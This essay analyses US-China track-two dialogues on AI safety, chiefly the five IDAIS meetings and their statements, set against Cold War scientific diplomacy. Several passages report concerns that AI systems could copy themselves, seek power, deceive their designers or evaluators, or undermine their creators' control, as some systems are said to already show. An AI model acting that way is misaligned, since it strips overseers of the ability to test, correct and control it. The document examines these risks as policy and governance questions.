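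Kubbig is more confident, crediting Pugwash and the Doty group with a major contribution to a "radical change" in the Soviet leadership's position. He describes them as an epistemic community in Haas's sense, and attributes their success to raising the subject at the right moment, building lasting networks, and looking for common interests. His point about timing is close to Rani's conclusion that if the scientists succeeded, it was because other considerations had already made the leaders receptive.

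The treaty, signed on 26 May 1972, limited each side to two small ABM sites, and later to one. Rani doubts that it did much directly to reduce the risk of war. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly, and neither country had been about to build a defence of its whole territory. She thinks the treaty mattered more because it improved relations and made later agreements easier to negotiate. If so, scientists probably helped bring about an agreement that made the Cold War somewhat safer. The Beijing statement's claim about averting catastrophe is stronger than this evidence supports.

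### Learning or adaptation

Rani suggests that Soviet leaders may have adopted the Americans' language about stability simply to show that they were ready to negotiate, rather than because they believed the argument. Their later conduct does not settle the matter. When the Soviet Union signed the START I treaty on offensive weapons in 1991, it declared that the agreement would be viable only if both sides complied with the ABM Treaty, as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) records. This could reflect a lasting conviction. But the United States had spent the 1980s trying to develop a new generation of missile defences, and the weaker Soviet Union would have wanted to stop them whatever its leaders thought about stability.

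Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, raised the same question about China in a 1996 article. A government *learns* when its basic beliefs about what makes it secure change, and *adapts* when it changes only its tactics to suit new circumstances. A government that has only adapted may reverse its policy when circumstances change again.

China denounced arms control in the 1960s as a superpower fraud, but by the 1990s it was joining treaties. Meanwhile, from 1988, the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences held regular talks with a group of Chinese scientists, some of them from the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. (Doty's committee at the American Academy had the same initials but was a different body.) In 2008 the two sides published a joint glossary of nuclear security terms in English and Chinese. The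 glossary is modest, but it addresses the kind of confusion over definitions that General Shanahan encountered in talks on military AI.

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, stopped testing nuclear weapons in July 1996 and signed the comprehensive test ban that September. The talks came first, and they gave Chinese weapons scientists a way to hear American arguments about verification. But China had also just finished a series of tests, the other nuclear powers had stopped or were stopping theirs, and non-nuclear states were pressing all of them for a ban. In a 1996 article, Johnston leaned towards explaining China's shift as adaptation, because China had mostly accepted agreements that required little sacrifice. The test ban was harder to explain this way, since it would freeze China's designs at a less advanced stage than America's. In a later book he attributed China's decision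 largely to concern for its international image, which would mean that image mattered more than scientific persuasion or a sense of common danger.

In the same year as Johnston's article, Kubbig saw "striking" parallels between relations with China and US-Soviet relations in the early 1960s. He recommended patient, quiet diplomacy and thought the foreign ministry would be the most receptive part of the Chinese government. He also warned that differences over values and foreign policy made common political interests hard to identify, a warning that still applies.

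### What is different about AI

The Soviet state owned every Soviet interceptor, so a scientist who persuaded Brezhnev had persuaded the person who controlled them. Private companies, by contrast, build most of the leading AI systems, and the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly warned that the most advanced capabilities are concentrating in a few countries and corporations. An American official who accepts the scientists' case still needs a law or an agreement to bind those companies. Chinese officials have more power over their companies, though a company may know much more than its regulator about what its systems can do. However, company researchers can attend the dialogues, and a chief executive who is persuaded there can change a company's practice without waiting for a treaty.

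Commercial secrecy, as well as government secrecy, limits what scientists can say in dialogues on AI. In December 1967 Doty could tell his Soviet counterparts that the United States had about 2,200 vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons, because his government had published the figure. The Americans worried most about mobile missiles, which were harder to see and count than submarines. AI models are harder still to see and count, since anyone who has the files can copy them. Laboratories also keep what they know about training models secret from domestic and foreign competitors, so a researcher at a dialogue may have to stay silent to protect his employer's trade secrets even where his government would let him speak.

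The science of AI safety is less settled than that of nuclear weapons, though the difference is easy to overstate. No two nuclear-armed powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so American strategists relied on abstract models of how leaders would behave in one. Kubbig describes the ABM debate as technical on the surface but ideologically charged, because the participants were also arguing about how they wanted to live with the other side. Still, both delegations understood what a warhead would do to a city, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether AI systems could escape human control.

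Chinese and Western AI researchers also rely less on unofficial meetings for contact with each other than Soviet and American scientists did. Soviet scientists in 1957 could rarely talk to Americans about security, and Rani's case for Pugwash depends heavily on that scarcity. Many Chinese and Western AI researchers, by contrast, have studied or worked in each other's countries. They do lack a place to discuss their governments' policies frankly, but a government that watches its delegates closely can prevent the meetings from providing one. In the early years of Pugwash, Soviet officials chose who could attend and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda.

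Above all, missile defence was expensive, and by 1972 the Soviet leaders may well have thought that it would not work. Governments and investors expect advanced AI to work and to make their countries richer and stronger, so the scientists in the AI dialogues are asking both sides to hold back on something they badly want.

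## The five International Dialogues on AI Safety and their statements

Historians can read what the Doty group discussed because the American Academy kept its minutes. Outsiders know about IDAIS mostly from the statements participants signed at its five meetings and from short accounts by the organisers and hosts.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, set up the first meeting. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who worked on it, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has organised the series since. The forum began as a FAR.AI project and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. IDAIS says the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, which removes one reason to doubt its motives. But the organisers are also participants, and four of the forum's staff signed the Venice statement.

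| Meeting | Partners of the organisers | Signatories | Session with officials or executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | 19, of whom 4 worked in China | none in the organisers' accounts |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | 25, of whom 13 worked in China | senior Chinese officials and chief executives |
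| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | 32, of whom 12 worked in China | policymakers |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 32, of whom 15 worked in China | senior Chinese officials and technology executives |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | the four founders and others | none in the hosts' accounts |

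The organisers say which country the officials came from only for the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and both times it was China. No account mentions an American official. Çuhadar found that uneven access to the two sides hinders transfer, and IDAIS seems to have had that problem since its second meeting.

### Ditchley Park

The scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley. Their statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. The four signatories from China were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of AI. Six others worked in the United States, and the rest in Canada, Britain and Switzerland or at the OECD. Almost all the signatories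 were academics or ran non-profits, and none came from the companies building the most capable models.

The organisers wanted to reach governments from the start. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI, 2023) lists informing "intergovernmental processes" as one purpose of the meeting.

The scientists wrote that uncontrolled AI development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". They warned that users could already easily get round AI systems' safety filters, that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control altogether. They added that even AI that did what its designers wanted could weaken existing institutions, but none of the later texts discusses this concern at length.

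The participants called on governments to make developers register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors should examine the developers of the most advanced models. Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments should fund academic and non-profit research in the same proportion. If a system crossed a red line, its operators should immediately shut down every copy.

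The signatories did not say what the red lines were, but they did call AI safety "a global public good", the phrase for which the Venice meeting later became known. The first statement therefore contained two of the series' main ideas, which the scientists developed over the next two meetings.

### Beijing

Five months later they listed the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, which the signatories called non-exhaustive:

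- *Replication and improvement.* No system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others as capable, without explicit human approval and help.
- *Power seeking.* No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- *Weapons.* No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
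- *Cyberattacks.* No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- *Deception.* No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit abilities, while the line on power seeking prohibits actions. This matters for enforcement because testers can try to draw out an ability before a company releases a model, but cannot watch everything the model does afterwards. The words "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" also require a good deal of judgement to apply. The signatories knew this, and asked for methods to make the lines testable before any system came near them. The ban on deception protects the other lines, because tests are of little use if a system can fool the people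 running them.

They also wanted countries to open their markets only to other countries whose AI rules met a global standard, as judged by an international audit. This is the harshest demand in the series, because auditors whom neither Washington nor Beijing controlled could shut a country's companies out of foreign markets.

The Chinese delegation had grown from four to thirteen and now included people from business. Besides Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, the signatories included Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI, and Edward Tian Suning, chairman of AsiaInfo. No one signed from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner like Bengio and Yao, signed for the first time.

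On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic, but they did not say this of the officials they met in Venice or Shanghai. Silicon UK quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who signed the statement, describing "remarkable agreement" on red lines, but he was talking about the forum's participants.

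### Venice

In Venice, the scientists wrote less about the dangers and more about institutions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) mentions loss of control and malicious use, and refers to the Beijing red lines for detail. Futurism, a technology news site, called the text "relatively vague" about what the risks were and how they might come about, which is fair if the Venice text is read alone.

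The statement is the most detailed of the first three about procedure. The signatories proposed an international body in which national safety authorities would agree on registering models, reporting incidents and planning for emergencies. They wanted developers of models above a set capability level to submit a *safety case*, an argument that the design is safe, as engineers do in other dangerous industries. That level would be low enough to give early warning before a model reached a red line. They also called for research on ways for states to check each other's safety claims, which might one day include mechanisms built into AI chips.

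In its most political sentence, the statement calls on states to "carve out" AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". This wording accepts that the competition will continue. It is doubtful that anyone can separate the two, because a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful to the country that has it. Verification research is easier to separate, because a government gains little by keeping secret the methods it uses to prove that it is complying with an agreement.

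The recommendations in the Venice statement exist in two versions. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024), published in the host institute's magazine, prints a version that sets the target for independent safety funds at a third of AI research and development. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy texts, says "a significant fraction". The two also define a safety case differently. Gardels's version requires developers to show a low probability of harm in a transparent way, while the AGORA copy requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Someone revised the text, but the dates do not show which wording came first. Whether an official policy matches the Venice statement may therefore depend on which version is used.

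The participants were more varied than before. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed, as did Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired Europe's standards committee on AI. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the first signatory from a leading Western laboratory. According to Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), the scientists presented the statement to policymakers on the second day and discussed with them how the international community might achieve the statement's goals.

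### Shanghai

The fourth meeting ended the day before the World AI Conference, China's main state-backed AI event, opened in the same city. The scientists had declared at the Beijing meeting that no AI system should be able to consistently deceive its makers. At the fourth meeting, sixteen months later, they wrote that some existing systems already showed a "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

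Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this a change from largely future risks to present ones. Brian Tse, the research organisation's chief executive, signed the statement, but the text supports this reading. The Ditchley scientists had described misuse as a current problem and loss of control as a future one. In Shanghai, the signatories said there was evidence bearing on loss of control too, though they still placed the loss of control itself in the future.

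The signatories asked for mandatory safety evaluations, research on systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" with an international body to coordinate standards. These red lines concern actions that AI must never take, whereas most of the Beijing red lines ruled out abilities. The new version is easier to apply now that capable models exist, since a company would not have to withdraw a model merely because it could do something dangerous. But it is harder to verify, because conduct is harder to test than ability.

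The signatories from China now included two people close to government, Wei Kai and Hu Naying. According to the list published by IDAIS, both worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which Concordia AI describes as important in safety evaluation, policy advice and standard-setting. They could carry ideas into official work more directly than a professor could. Official work may also have influenced the dialogue, because their institute had issued safety commitments for Chinese companies in December 2024, seven months before the meeting. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, an American who advised xAI, also signed.

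The scientists presented their text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Around the same time, Hinton also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, and Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Official summaries of these meetings exist, so the evidence does not depend on the organisers. According to Concordia AI, Chen talked about balancing development with safety, and the summaries do not mention any specific danger.

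Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* described the statement as the first global call to keep AI systems under human control. This is wrong, because the Ditchley scientists had asked for "sufficient human control" in 2023, but it suggests how a Chinese business outlet wanted readers to see a text named after Shanghai. Yao told the outlet that the city could become one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safety.

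### London

In London, the scientists focused on attacks by non-state actors. They expected groups with very little capacity to gain, within a year, some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed, and they thought some damage was now likely. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wrote that in two years AI systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at laboratory troubleshooting and writing experimental protocols.

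Other unofficial talks had already covered misuse by non-state actors. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy reported in March 2026 that it had discussed the subject in Munich that February, in separate dialogues with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. If a government later adopts this concern, the London meeting will be only one possible source.

The practical demands are the most specific in the series. Governments and developers should agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delay in release, and set them in "a legal compact", not only in voluntary promises. Developers should give trusted defenders early access to repair weaknesses, and check the identity of anyone using the most capable models. For *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and no one can recall, developers should remove dangerous biological data before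 training. Although the text concerns criminals and terrorists, these measures would burden companies in both countries. Identity checks would mostly affect companies that sell access to closed models, including the leading American laboratories, while the rules on open weights would affect the many Chinese companies that publish theirs.

In other respects the scientists asked for less. The phrase "red line" does not appear in the London text, which Tsinghua University published in full. In 2024 they had said that no system should be able to carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, but in 2026 they asked developers of systems with advanced cyber capabilities to test them, delay their release and give them to verified defenders first. The signatories did not discuss whether the earlier line had been crossed, which depends on how much the systems did "autonomously". They also dropped the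 international body and the audit of national rules, and asked each leading country to build its own capacity for testing. They no longer demanded a third of research spending or used the word "existential", which had appeared in the Ditchley and Beijing statements. They mentioned loss of control once, near the end, as a danger that the trouble in cyberspace should warn people about.

The historical comparison had also changed, from Cold War cooperation in the Beijing statement to Chernobyl in the London one. The London signatories argued that an AI catastrophe would destroy public trust in the same way as the Chernobyl disaster, which set back nuclear power for decades. This argument appeals to the interests of governments and companies that want AI to succeed, and is probably more likely to persuade them than a warning about extinction.

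In London, the scientists also wrote that leading jurisdictions, above all the United States and China, had "a particular responsibility for coordination". At Ditchley they had written about the responsibility of "leading AI nations" without naming any.

### What the texts leave out

None of the full texts from Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London mentions American export controls on advanced chips, probably the most bitter AI dispute between the United States and China. The Beijing signatories came closest when they called for stopping the spread of the most dangerous technologies "while ensuring broad access" to the benefits of AI. An American could read this as leaving room for controls, and a Chinese reader could take it as an objection to them. Such wording makes a joint text possible, but officials cannot tell from the signatures what either side thinks about chips.

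The statements also leave out military AI, apart from the ban on helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Participants in other forums have raised the subject. At a roundtable in Athens in December 2025, lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation were among seven areas for red lines, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). The non-profit warned that its list did not represent full consensus. Scientists would find it hard to agree on weapons while their governments are arming against each other.

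None of the statements blames a government. The Ditchley signatories asked states to "rein in reckless competition" without saying who was competing recklessly. The London statement dropped even this mild criticism and treated non-state actors as the wrongdoers. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks covered every AI system, including any run by an intelligence service. The London measures target people who might acquire what states already have, and the signatories did not ask states to give anything up.

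### Two sentences in two languages

The scientists publish in English and Chinese, and the versions sometimes differ in ways that bear on what each side has acknowledged.

The Chinese version of the 2023 Ditchley statement translated "AI safety is a global public good" as a claim that AI safety is 全球的共同利益, the world's "common interest". To economists, a public good is something that everyone benefits from whether or not they paid, such as clean air. People therefore tend to supply too little of it, which is the reason for asking governments to pay. Calling safety a common interest doesn't make that argument, and hardly any government would deny that it is one. The 2024 Venice translation used the standard economic term, 全球公共产品, which appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品",全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). The Chinese wording therefore became more exact, while the English phrase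 did not change.

The key sentence of the London statement calls on states to "recognise the common threat" and "commit to prevention efforts". The English "recognise" could mean either noticing a threat or acknowledging it. The official Chinese version uses 认识到, which means to realise or become aware of something, and a government could do this without saying anything in public. Chinese diplomats use a different verb, 承认, when one state formally recognises another. The second half of the Chinese sentence is stronger than the English because it calls on states to commit to working together (共同努力) against the threat, while the English doesn't include "together".

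Other differences in the London text are harder to explain. An English footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without a government's authorisation. A criminal gang that hacks on a government's orders would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one, and Washington and Beijing regularly quarrel over accusations about such gangs. The English text ends with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, and the Chinese with hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The mismatched figures look like a mistake or a leftover from different drafts, and the difference between the footnotes may be one too. Still, if two governments each quoted their own version, they would be citing slightly different statements.

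The Chinese version was sometimes less cautious than the English one. The Ditchley scientists wrote in English that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but in Chinese that it *will* (将) pose one.

### What a signature recognises

Anyone who signs one of these statements explicitly accepts that a danger threatens both countries. It is less clear whether signers also accept that the other side is sincere. A Western scientist who thought his Chinese colleagues were reciting a government line would have little reason to sign with them three or four times, as several signatories have done. Ord's remark about the agreement in Beijing suggests that he believed the Chinese participants meant what they said.

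The statements do not call for governments to trust each other. In Venice the scientists called for methods that would let states verify one another's claims, which is sensible because each side would have a motive to cheat. An official could therefore accept every sentence of the Venice statement and still doubt that the other government was sincere.

The signatories come closer to recognising China's standing, partly through how the meetings are organised. Two of the four founders teach at Tsinghua. Chinese institutions were partners for two of the five meetings, where about half the signatories worked in China, compared with roughly a fifth at Ditchley. In London, the scientists gave the United States and China the same responsibility to coordinate in a single sentence, which implies that coordination cannot succeed without either country. This recognises China's importance, but it doesn't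 settle grievances such as the dispute over distillation.

### Whether the signatories needed convincing

A sceptic could reasonably say that IDAIS collects signatures from people who would have signed anyway. In May 2023, five months before Ditchley, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had already put experts on record that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. At the first meeting, Russell said that developers who could not show their systems to be safe "cannot build or deploy their systems", a view he already held.

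The participants changed from one meeting to the next. Fourteen of the 25 people who signed in Beijing had not signed at Ditchley, and nine of the fourteen worked in China. Most of them could have held these views for years without stating them in a joint text with foreigners. Three of the new signatories, Zhang Peng, Li Hang and Edward Tian, did not sign in Venice or Shanghai, although Tang Jie, the chief scientist at Zhang's company, Zhipu, signed in Venice. Executives may find it easier to attend a meeting in their own city.

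The objection also applies less to the statements' details than to their general alarm. Someone who already feared losing control of AI had not necessarily accepted an international audit that could close markets, or a ban on models able to copy themselves. Participants had to agree on these points, or at least decide not to object. The organisers do not say in their accounts who wrote the first drafts, and texts this long are unlikely to be written from scratch in two or three days. If the forum's staff bring a draft, participants may contribute mainly by deleting parts of it.

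### The organisers' case for the format

Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* says that the organisers reduce catastrophic risk through "shared understanding and collaboration" among the most important actors. This is a hope, and the page does not explain how the understanding reaches a ministry. Gardels argues more fully that money and national rivalry have put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to correct this.

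Gardels's case is weakest in its use of the word "disinterested". The signatories include the chief executive of Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research, an Anthropic researcher and an adviser to xAI. Their involvement makes the statements more useful by showing that some people inside the race are worried about it, but they have careers and shares to protect. Gardels also credits Pugwash with influence on several treaties, a claim that the evidence on the test ban and missile defence doesn't fully support.

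A more modest defence is that a joint statement gives officials information they cannot get from research papers, namely which claims leading American and Chinese scientists will sign together. The Center for AI Safety aimed to create something similar, which it called *common knowledge*, where people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this. Common knowledge helps people who are afraid of being the only one to speak, but it helps governments much less, because they cannot learn from a scientist's signature what another government will do.

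### Negotiated statements and open letters

Open letters can create common knowledge with less effort, since people sign them without travelling or negotiating. In September 2025 campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. The Verge reported that more than 70 organisations signed, as did Hinton, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. The campaign thus gained signatories from all three leading American laboratories at once, which IDAIS had not done in four meetings. Bengio, Russell and Zeng Yi also supported it, so the two efforts share some of their best-known supporters.

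The campaign's text sets no specific red lines, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*, and only suggests candidates, including bans on lethal autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear warfare. People can sign an open letter demanding red lines while disagreeing about where to draw them, and the text can include military uses because nobody has to defend the exact wording to a colleague from a rival country. The 25 people in Beijing had to agree on five definitions, and they left military uses out.

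A negotiated text is therefore better evidence than a letter of what both sides accept, but it is a poor guide to what they care about most, because it leaves out the subjects that divide them. A letter better shows how many people care. The campaign also gave governments a deadline, which lets outsiders say when governments have failed. The IDAIS scientists have not set a deadline in any of their full texts.

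A World Economic Forum (2025) article on red lines for AI behaviour noted that IDAIS had explored a similar idea and published it in the Beijing statement. The Global Call followed six months later. The campaigners may not have got the idea from IDAIS, because experts had used the phrase "red lines" elsewhere, but the five Beijing definitions were available to anyone who wanted to draft something more exact. Neither the business forum nor the campaign speaks for a government, so their use of the idea does not mean it has reached official policy.

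## What participants report from other unofficial meetings on AI

IDAIS has issued a statement after every meeting. Most other unofficial dialogues on AI publish less, and outsiders know them mainly through participants' interviews and articles. Some participants credit their meetings with a statement that the American and Chinese presidents made in November 2024 about AI and nuclear weapons, which is a bolder claim than the IDAIS organisers make.

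### Brookings and Tsinghua

In July 2019 Tsinghua University devoted a session of its annual peace forum to AI. Afterwards, people from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether Brookings and Tsinghua could start a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian recounts this in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion among members of both delegations. The first round took place that October, and the teams had met fourteen times by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute have paid for the meetings, and Berggruen also hosted IDAIS in Venice.

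For the first few years the teams published nothing. Before the early rounds, they exchanged memos explaining how each side understood a subject. Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue, thinks the most useful memos described how military AI can fail. An official who believes that a rival does not understand the dangers will expect the rival to rush, and may conclude that his own country must too. Each team learned from the memos that the other understood the dangers, and Meserole says this helped them argue against people who wanted to field such systems early. The argument only works if the experts who wrote the memos have some influence over the officers who buy the weapons.

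Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed war games for the meetings. She wrote the scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident, and in the later games Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The sides took turns to propose scenarios. Schneider found that the differences between their choices gave each side an early warning of what the other feared most, but she did not say what the differences were.

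The teams also compiled a glossary, without trying to agree on common definitions. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared definitions that their governments' agencies had published, beginning with six entries that included "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". Dong Ting of Tsinghua said the work created "conceptual meeting points" when other exchanges were becoming difficult. When her group discussed "meaningful human control", its members wanted to understand why the two countries defined it differently. A glossary of this kind helps participants recognise each other's sincerity.

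R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that it has lasted seven years because it takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues", he says, so outsiders can explore where policies might overlap before governments have settled them, and governments keep "total deniability". He has heard Chinese participants worry that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, and he considers it significant that people in Beijing now admit the technology is moving faster than their government.

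Xiao believes the dialogue achieved its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts. She also said that tension between the two countries had limited its progress, and that the meetings became harder as sanctions increased.

### Thailand, May 2024

Americans and Chinese from a different unofficial series met in Thailand around the time of the first official talks on AI in Geneva. The series had begun discussing AI around 2018. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* quotes Shanahan, the retired general, and a former senior official who asked not to be named.

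The former official said that the Chinese participants had wanted to discuss broad principles and that the Americans moved the conversation "from principles to practice". In one exercise, an algorithm failure caused an imaginary country's weapon to kill a pilot from another country. The players realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the first country could show that it had tested the weapon carefully. The group began to draft guidelines for testing such weapons and for investigating accidents, so that a country would not return a faulty weapon to service before finding the cause. This is an American account of what the Chinese learned, and a Chinese participant might describe the exercise differently.

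The American team had unusually direct links to its government. It met Pentagon officials before leaving for Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. Former officials can also "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. The former official assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence for China, and did not mind, because a report through intelligence channels would reach the Chinese government faster. Messages therefore probably reached officials, but these contacts don't show that officials acted on them.

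One anonymous participant claimed a larger effect, saying that AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023 if track-two meetings had not made officials on both sides comfortable with the subject. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, credits official work. He told PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026) that he and his Chinese counterpart prepared the proposal for AI talks for the two presidents. Both accounts could be true if the unofficial meetings made the subject familiar and the two advisers then took it up.

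### The digital economy dialogue

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations holds its digital economy dialogue with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Participants speak off the record but can publish what they agree on, as they did after the eighth round in Beijing in October 2025.

The participants agreed on some points of vocabulary. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so it does not exactly match the American term "AI security", which mostly refers to weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. The participants also recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres, and that leading laboratories and safety experts hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, shielded from pressures in the two countries' relationship.

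Unlike the IDAIS signatories, this group wrote about export controls. The Americans recognised that China's restrictions on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, were affecting American chip and defence companies. The Chinese acknowledged that their own industry could lose market share because of the restrictions. Admitting in writing that the trade conflict hurts one's own country is harder than agreeing that terrorists are dangerous. But the Chinese delegation included people from the semiconductor and electronics industries, who had a commercial interest in the looser chip controls that the group recommended.

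On the last day of the meeting, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and postponed several of their trade measures. The participants called this encouraging but did not claim credit for it. Negotiators must have begun working on the deal before the group finished its text.

### Singapore's consensus

Unusually, Singapore's government invited the scientists itself. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first Singapore Consensus in 2025, which sorted research on AI safety into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from the country's media and technology regulator said the consensus offered "a common language for international collaboration".

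A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. Hu Naying, who had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, also contributed. The list of contributors includes nobody from an American government agency. Everyone took part as an individual, and the report describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

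The contributors added a fourth area, preparing society for accidents and misuse, because incidents over the past year had convinced them that prevention was not enough. They also listed ten principles for managing AI agents, including that people must be able to interrupt the agents. They argued that countries would lose little competitive advantage by sharing much of this research, since every country benefits from better ways to measure and manage risks.

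Company researchers may have joined in such numbers because it is easier to agree on what to study than on what to forbid. The host government can easily use the results because its own officials acted as the secretariat, but that does little to bring them into policy in Washington or Beijing. The consensus is also a poor independent check on IDAIS, since all four IDAIS founders sat on its steering committee, as did Meserole, who had helped start the Brookings dialogue.

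### The Lima statement

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never jointly said this before (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

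In April 2024, seven months before the American and Chinese presidents met in Lima, Brookings reported that its team and Tsinghua's had agreed in their unofficial dialogue that humans must control "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation and had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, later said its members were proud that the presidents had endorsed this principle. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of the dialogue with laying the groundwork for the presidents' agreement. The four tests of transfer partly support this claim.

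The Lima statement closely matches the experts' agreement in content. The United States, Britain and France had earlier promised human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*). Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, see the Lima statement as echoing that promise. But Biden and Xi promised human control only of the decision itself, which is nearer to what the experts had agreed. Still, a Chinese negotiator who wanted to narrow an American draft could have arrived at the same words without help from Brookings.

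The American government committed itself to the principle in its 2022 nuclear strategy, well before the experts published their agreement. In 2023 Sullivan announced that Washington would seek a global accord on it, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. The timing fits better with the dialogue having influenced China. In September 2024, five months after the Brookings article, China declined to sign a declaration in Seoul that called for human control of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Xi endorsed the principle. China's position may have changed less than this suggests, because the Seoul text covered "all actions" concerning nuclear weapons, and China may have accepted the narrower principle all along.

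The sentence could have reached officials through the people involved in the dialogue. Kahl knew the people in Biden's administration, and the Tsinghua centre drew on a pool of nearly thirty Chinese experts. Neither team has named an official who took the sentence from the dialogue. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) recalls "more than a year of negotiation", though he told PBS that it took nearly a year. He calls track two dialogue valuable but does not connect it with Lima.

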